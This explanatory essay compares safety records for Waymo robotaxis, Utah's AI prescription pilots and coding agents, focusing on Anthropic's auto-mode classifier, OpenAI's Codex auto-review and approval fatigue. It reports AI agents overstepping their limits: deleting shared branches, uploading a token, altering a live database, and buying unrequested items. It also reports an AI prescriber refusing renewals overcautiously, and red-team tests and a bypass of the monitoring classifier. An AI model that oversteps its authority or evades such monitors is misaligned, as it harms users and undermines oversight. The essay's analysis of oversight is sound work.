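Waymo has the longest record of driving without a human at the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They adjusted the human rates to reflect where in each city Waymo drives most. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The study counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

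The human baseline is the most disputed part of such comparisons. Companies must report even minor driverless crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers never call the police. Kusano and colleagues therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that about 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%. The estimate could be wrong for these four cities, but it would have to be very wrong to eliminate the difference. This objection applies less to serious crashes because few go unreported, but there are far fewer of them.

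A second objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk or exhausted and those in old cars without modern safety equipment. Whether that average is a fair standard depends on what the robotaxi replaces, and it is too easy to beat if the robotaxi replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car.

The insurer Swiss Re provided a somewhat more independent comparison, although Waymo employees co-wrote it. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers in the same places would be expected to have 78 and 26 over that distance, so Waymo's claims were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with newer human-driven cars only, they were 86% and 90% lower, so the age of human-driven cars explains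 little of the gap.

With only two injury claims, the true average could be as high as 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be as small as 72%, even if the human baseline is exactly right. Some claims were also still open and might have closed without payment. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which the insured driver may be to blame, so they are a useful check on the police data.

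Both studies support the view that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, but they do not cover every kind of driving that Waymo now does. Kusano and colleagues left out freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in November 2025. A rare mistake is more likely to kill someone at higher speeds, so the record on city streets is weaker evidence of safety on freeways.

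A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct their software. Austin's school district reported violations even after Waymo said it had made an earlier fix. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A crash rate would have been slow to reveal the school bus problem, because a car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it.

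## AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI systems can take over some prescribing, with physician reviews reduced in stages. Prescribing mistakes are harder to spot than a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, which bystanders can see. A wrongly renewed prescription looks like any other at the pharmacy, and months may pass before it harms anyone.

The mandated check is a clinician's authorization. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that laws limiting prescribing to licensed professionals have underpinned American medicine for over 100 years.

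### How the state sets a rule aside

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can agree with a company to suspend a state rule for up to 12 months and extend the agreement twice. The agency that enforces the rule also has to sign. For prescribing, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company and a defined set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

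Utah cannot waive federal law. But the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The office wants evidence on whether the old rules should change. Its objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it has more reason to want the trials to succeed than a regulator concerned only with safety would.

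### Doctronic and Nolla

In Utah, the startup Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025, and patients could use the service by early 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

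Nolla Health's AI, approved in October 2026, goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the AI's three stages of review. The AI can treat only mild acne, and only with preapproved topical drugs.

| Physician's role | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
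| Reviews every decision afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks an audit sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly sample |

The state has since lengthened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. In January, Medical Economics (2026) had already reported a figure of 250 per drug class.

Accounts differ on how many renewals are reviewed in the second stage. The agreement requires a review of every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10%.

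### What 100, 250 or 500 cases can show

If physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is still 3% by the rule of three. After 500 cases without errors, the bound falls to 0.6%. For Doctronic, the bound is 1.2% after 250 renewals without errors, and would fall to 0.24% after another 1,000 without errors.

The next table gives the chance that a problem of a given frequency occurs at least once.

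| Frequency of the problem | In 100 cases | In 250 | In 500 | In 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

Skin irritation is a common side effect of acne creams, so it should appear among Nolla's first 100 patients. A severe allergic reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 probably won't appear among the first 500. If the service then grew to 50,000 patients, about five would have that reaction.

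Physicians can also miss problems because they review the AI's decision using the information it gathered, often before the patient has taken the drug. They can catch a bad decision but may never learn of a bad outcome. If a patient leaves out part of their medical history, the omission may mislead both the physician and the AI. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that its chair, Alan Smith, raised the problem of missing histories at a meeting in May.

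The first stage avoids the weakness that Taneja and Weber found in records of human-approved actions. Doctronic must report how often physicians disagree with the AI, so the record includes the AI's mistakes that physicians stop.

### How the drug list changes the answer

Nolla's short list of drugs makes a small record easier to accept because it limits the harm an undetected error can do. It excludes, for example, isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. A 3% error rate would be alarming for blood thinners but may be tolerable for creams that usually do no worse than cause a rash. The list offers less protection against a wrong diagnosis, because a patient with a different skin disease may go weeks without the right treatment.

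Doctronic's list is much riskier. It includes more than 30 cardiovascular drugs, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, several diabetes drugs, and steroids such as prednisone. If the cardiovascular drugs form one group, 250 renewals spread evenly would give each drug fewer than nine. In practice, a few popular drugs would supply most of the cases, and the rest would advance on the record of those few.

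Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs on the list. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and the state has since removed it. For blood thinners, the memo proposed questions about bleeding before each refill and a physician visit at about day 90. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. Board members recognized a risk from their knowledge of the drug that might easily not have shown up in 250 renewals.

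The same memo considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. The office decided only to encourage this, partly because, it said, the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposed requiring current laboratory results for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, which weakens that argument.

### Early results

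The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time.

The second review covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could only raise the agreement figure. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, the share with no objection from either physician would have been about 86%. A fair comparison would require a second physician to review random samples of both the approved and the questioned renewals.

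Neither physician supported the AI in 3% of its recommended renewals, which would be seven or eight cases in 250. A request for more information does not imply harm, though. By about the third month, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

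The AI's errors were more often on the cautious side. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but it would also change the system whose record the state is measuring. The original agreement does not require Doctronic to restart the count after an update.

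The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They know the system well, but their employer wants it to advance. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the state has begun an independent evaluation and that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is reasonable, but equal rates of disagreement can hide errors of different severity.

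Doctronic's proposal had cited another company study, of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That result is weak evidence about renewals, which often depend on how a patient has responded to a drug over months or years.

### Moving forward and going back

In the original agreement, a stage ends after a certain number of patients. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks. One benchmark is the share of requests that the AI approves, which a system could maximize by approving everything.

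The state has since described a stricter process. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it advances, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic also needs the office's approval to leave the first stage. Advancing therefore now depends on both volume and results, although officials have more discretion than they would with a published pass mark. Seven months into the program, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance.

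The original agreement has no rule for bringing back full review. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end it at any time. The state has since said it can modify the trial as well as cancel it, so officials could restore advance approval, but they aren't required to at any particular error rate.

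This matters most in the last stage. With a 5% sample, a new fault would cause an average of 20 bad renewals before a physician reviewed one, and patients would already have the drugs. Dodge's sampling plan would then restore full inspection automatically, but in Utah an official would have to decide to do so.

### Reporting errors and paying for them

Doctronic reports to the state each month on approvals, refusals, complaints and disagreements with physicians. It also has to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition may leave out many harms, because a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal may go to a hospital with no connection to Doctronic. The patient's original doctor may not know about the renewal either, because Doctronic does not alert them, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some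 debate* (2026).

The state has some other sources of information. Patients can complain to the office directly, and pharmacists can refer a doubtful renewal to a physician at Doctronic. The office also audits the companies and says it verifies their key figures. A stronger check would be to contact a random sample of patients a few months later, or to compare their hospital visits with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

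In later stages Doctronic's AI will decide by itself, but a Doctronic physician's name will stay on the prescription. An expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said the company had acknowledged liability for problems its AI causes. Yet its terms of service had included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

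Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out a company's liability for such errors. Doctronic has AI malpractice insurance, and the state requires companies to carry such insurance or self-insure.

The physician named on the prescription is less personally accountable than that suggests. The state's public guidance describes licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". But in Doctronic's original agreement, the Division promised not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if that physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider, though patients can still sue.

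### Objections from physicians

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's commerce department, replied that AI could cut costs and widen access in low-risk parts of medicine.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the trial began. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or the drug may have stopped working.

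The state refused the board's request for immediate suspension in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This was a good reason not to suspend immediately, but it did not settle whether the AI should later work without advance approval. The state also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its next public meeting, in May.

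The two sides have since set up a joint working group that now considers new proposals. The launch was rushed in that the state left out the board best placed to challenge it, and the later changes to the drug list suggest that earlier consultation would have helped. But the state did not loosen the human check early.

In June the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The early figures support this objection because they measure how often physicians accept the AI's reading of a case and give little information about what happens to patients afterward. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was following the process as designed and that physicians would stay involved throughout (*Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*).

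The state's best argument is that the existing system is also imperfect. Many clinics approve refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. In its May memo, the state cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. A service that renews a needed drug within minutes could prevent some of those deaths.

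But only some patients miss doses because they cannot get a renewal, and the state does not yet have strong evidence that Doctronic's service helps. The memo also acknowledged that a pharmacist or an emergency physician meets the patient, while the AI converses by text. To show that the AI is at least as safe as ordinary care, Utah would need to measure how often human clinicians wrongly renew the same drugs. It could give independent reviewers a mix of AI and human renewals without saying which were which.

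## Approval prompts in coding agents

A programmer using an AI coding agent may face hundreds of approval requests in a day, most of them for harmless actions. In Utah, by comparison, a physician approves 250 AI prescription renewals before a group of drugs can move to the next stage.

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Traditionally, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for permission before running a command or changing a file. This approval prompt is the mandated check, but the company that makes the agent sets the rule, and users can usually switch the prompt off.

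Coding agents have approval prompts because they sometimes take steps the user did not intend. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists incidents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. In each case, the agent was working toward the user's goal. Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour outage after an AI tool reportedly deleted a hosting environment, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*, though Amazon blamed human error.

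### Users loosened the check first

Users were switching off the prompts long before Anthropic changed the rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user stops it.) Anthropic took this as a sign that these users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argued that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

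The interruptions are only modest evidence of safety oversight. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

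Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. These users had in effect relaxed the checks on their own, without having to show a record of reliability and with no rule for tightening the checks again.

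People pay less attention to approval prompts as they see more of them, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem about as likely as others to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who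 knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though the likeliest explanation is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts.

One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they had worried about permissions at first, but then kept seeing similar requests: "So after that, I stopped caring".

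Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also give the user more to think about than a typical prompt, which shows a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the prompts people see most often carry the least information.

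### An automated reviewer becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans. By November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted use and a configuration for US health-privacy law still started with manual prompts.

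Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each one. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders the actions that the first stage flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise persuade it to allow an action it should block.

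When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user.

Whether this loosened the check depends on how the user worked before. Auto mode is stricter for a user who had bypassed all permissions, and it also sets aside the broadest of users' own rules. For someone who read every prompt carefully, Anthropic conceded, it is "arguably a regression". Anthropic's test for changing the default was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, a check the company itself said was working poorly.

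OpenAI had released something similar in April for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent can answer those requests instead of the user. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

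OpenAI was slower to change the default. In August, users still had to turn on automatic review, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the settings for the company's own staff. They turn on automatic review but also keep Codex in a sandbox and limit which internet addresses it can reach, so a mistaken approval can do less damage.

### What 1,053 testers caught

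Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

The testers rejected 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two caught, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

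| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they caught. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that get past the classifier seem to be harder for people to catch too.

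Letting the classifier advise and a person decide would be much worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. The experiment did not include a warning, which would probably have made them more careful.

Testers also grew less attentive, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

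Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It says that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, and that the mode makes its newer models more practical for long tasks. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. Developers protecting their own work might check more carefully, but they would have to catch over six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier, and the surveys of working developers give little reason to expect that.

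A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so recognizing them did not require knowing much about the user's wishes. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, does not authorize overwriting its history.

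A human reviewer should have the greatest advantage here, because users know what they meant. The experiment with paid testers did not measure that advantage.

### Sessions that were already under suspicion

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It had a model grade them for harm. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

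These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are not failure rates. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions, which tend to run longer, set off more false alarms. The bias could also run the other way and hide some of auto mode's advantage.

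Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different projects, or more experience, than those who kept the prompts.

Anthropic could remove the first problem by publishing the number of sessions in each mode alongside the number with serious harm. It would have to assign the mode at random to remove the second.

### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks that succeeded. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate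 of the miss rate in ordinary work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If each scenario is counted once, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 4%. The bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

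The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because even without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, equivalent to about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. The evidence for OpenAI's automatic review is clearer. Attacks on a GPT-5.6 model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. However, a competitor paid for that comparison, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published it.

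Simon Willison, a software developer who had warned of a disaster involving coding agents, asked for more independent confirmation of these results. On August 26, twelve days after the default changed, a security researcher reported getting past auto mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the configuration, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The samples were tiny, but they showed that a perfect score against one set of attacks does not carry over to new ones.

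Independent researchers have also tested how well auto mode catches an agent's mistakes when no attacker is involved. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave the agent tasks with a clear goal but left unclear which files or systems it could touch, or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier never judged some of them. The classifier missed 70% of those it did judge, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work tested. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

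| Dangerous actions tested | Who ran the test | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks inserted into coding work, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, through a vendor | 11% |
| Real cases of agents going too far (earlier version) | Anthropic | 17% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks (earlier version) | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

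A single miss rate for the classifier would therefore mean little, because the rate depends on the mix of actions and nobody has published the mix in ordinary use. Nobody has measured how many of the ambiguous actions a human reviewer would have caught either, so the 81% figure does not show that people would do better.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared automated reviewers on 682 tasks designed to cause harm if an agent carries them out naively. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and 14.8% with auto mode, about a quarter less. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so this tests auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. Caper, the team's own system, had the lowest rate, 6.7%. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges the effects before making them permanent. The team had an interest in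 Caper's success, but the idea also addresses a weakness of human prompts, since a command's wording often does not reveal its effect.

### From programmers to everyone else

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps do not write software. Anthropic noted that its published data applied only to Claude Code, so the case for this change relies partly on evidence from a different setting.

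Human reviewers may perform quite differently when an agent handles everyday tasks instead of code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who saw a plain-language prompt for every action blocked 60% of these seven actions, over four times the rate at which the paid testers caught dangerous commands.

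The two figures are not directly comparable. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to grow tired, and overreach was common enough to keep them alert. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless. Still, the result suggests that the 13.6% figure reflects the design and number of the prompts as well as the limits of human attention. Anthropic's comparison does not show that automated review would beat a few well-written prompts.

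Yan also tested a version in which a model screened the actions first. The model flagged all seven actions that went too far and left the decision to the user, who approved 46% of them. In a third version, users set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

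### Why a log of approvals is not a record of reliability

An agent's approval log records people's decisions, and it shows a failure only if someone noticed one. A log of 10,000 approved actions can therefore look clean even if some of them were failures, so it doesn't justify fewer prompts on its own.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of them would reject one or two on average. The log would record the other eight or nine as approvals, indistinguishable from the safe commands. The table shows how the log changes with the reviewers' attention, using the rates from Anthropic's experiment.

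| Share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch | Dangerous commands rejected, on average | Dangerous commands logged as approved | Chance that the log shows no dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 16% |
| 13.6% (overall) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 23% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 60% |

As reviewers tire, they reject fewer dangerous commands, so the log makes the agent look safer. Rejections fall by 70% between the first row and the last, although the agent has not changed. Someone who responded by raising the threshold for requiring approval would be reducing oversight of the agent because its reviewers were tired.

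If the log showed no dangerous commands, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 in 10,000, even though the true rate in this example is 10 in 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people notice every failure.

Taneja and Weber's objection to approval records concerned attentive reviewers, who stop bad actions. An inattentive reviewer creates the opposite problem by letting bad actions through, which are then logged as successes. Someone reading an approval log cannot tell which kind of reviewer produced it.

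Rejections are also hard to interpret. At Anthropic's reported 3% rate, users would refuse about 300 of the 10,000 commands, and only one or two of those refusals would be of dangerous commands. People also refuse commands because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy approach. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers reported stepping in because of a misunderstood task, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

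Approvals have mixed causes too. Salerno and colleagues found that people click through familiar prompts out of habit, fatigue or a need to meet a deadline. They warn against treating repeated approval as proof that the user wants the system to make the same decision automatically. A tool that learns from past choices could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

A log of the classifier's decisions would be better but would still need interpretation. If the classifier performed as it did in Anthropic's experiment, it would block about nine of the ten dangerous commands. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, it would also block about 40 harmless ones. Someone would have to examine the blocked commands to tell which were dangerous, and check a random sample of the allowed ones to find what the classifier missed.

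Planted test commands, like those in Anthropic's experiment, can be used to measure the share of dangerous commands a reviewer catches. Dividing the number of real dangerous commands the reviewer rejected by that share gives an estimate of how many there were in total. With so few rejections, the estimate is very rough. One rejection at a detection rate of 13.6% suggests about seven dangerous commands, but the 95% confidence interval runs from fewer than one to about 41.

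Many users lack even a basic record to start from. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### What brings the prompts back

Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. In scripted use, the agent stops instead because nobody is there to approve actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule, under which Codex stops its current work after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

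These tightening rules are automatic, like the return to full inspection in Dodge's sampling plan, and chance alone should rarely trigger them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 actions to produce 20 mistaken blocks. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. They are probably not independent, because an agent may try something similar after a refusal, but a run of blocks is still a reasonable sign that something has gone wrong.

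The rules respond only to actions that the classifier recognizes as dangerous, so an agent could do a great deal of damage through actions the classifier wrongly allows without triggering a return to prompts. By Anthropic's own figures, manual approval is also a weaker check than the classifier it replaces. It may work better than those figures suggest, because a user who has seen few prompts that day is less likely to be tired of them, and the sudden return to manual approval serves as a warning.

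These rules also apply to one session at a time. Anthropic's announcement sets no miss rate or number of incidents at which the company would restore prompts for everyone, though administrators can turn auto mode off for their own organizations.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organizations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

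Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It earlier wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such work. But this is only advice, and a user who has never read it gets the default. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for a firmer rule: a person would always have to approve irreversible actions with wide effects if a mistake would do more harm than the agent's record could justify risking.

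Such a rule might take very little of people's time. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. Asking about only those would mean one prompt for every 125 actions, few enough that people might read them. However, the estimate relied on a model to classify each action, and the rule would work only if software could recognize an irreversible action before it ran.

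## Loosening approval thresholds for AI agents on a measured record

Users of coding agents who switched off approval prompts did not have to measure how often the agent failed. Researchers and companies have proposed more orderly schemes that grant each permission based on the agent's record and can later revoke it.

### What the proposals count, grant and withdraw

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator does most of the planning and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent takes the lead. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. Under the paper's proposal, an outside body, such as a government institute, would issue an "autonomy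 certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may run. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays within that level, and the outside body would run its own tests.

These certificates rely on testing rather than service experience. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets more help from a user in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The result shows how much help the agent needs, but not how bad its failures are. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks could still make a ruinous payment in the other 5%.

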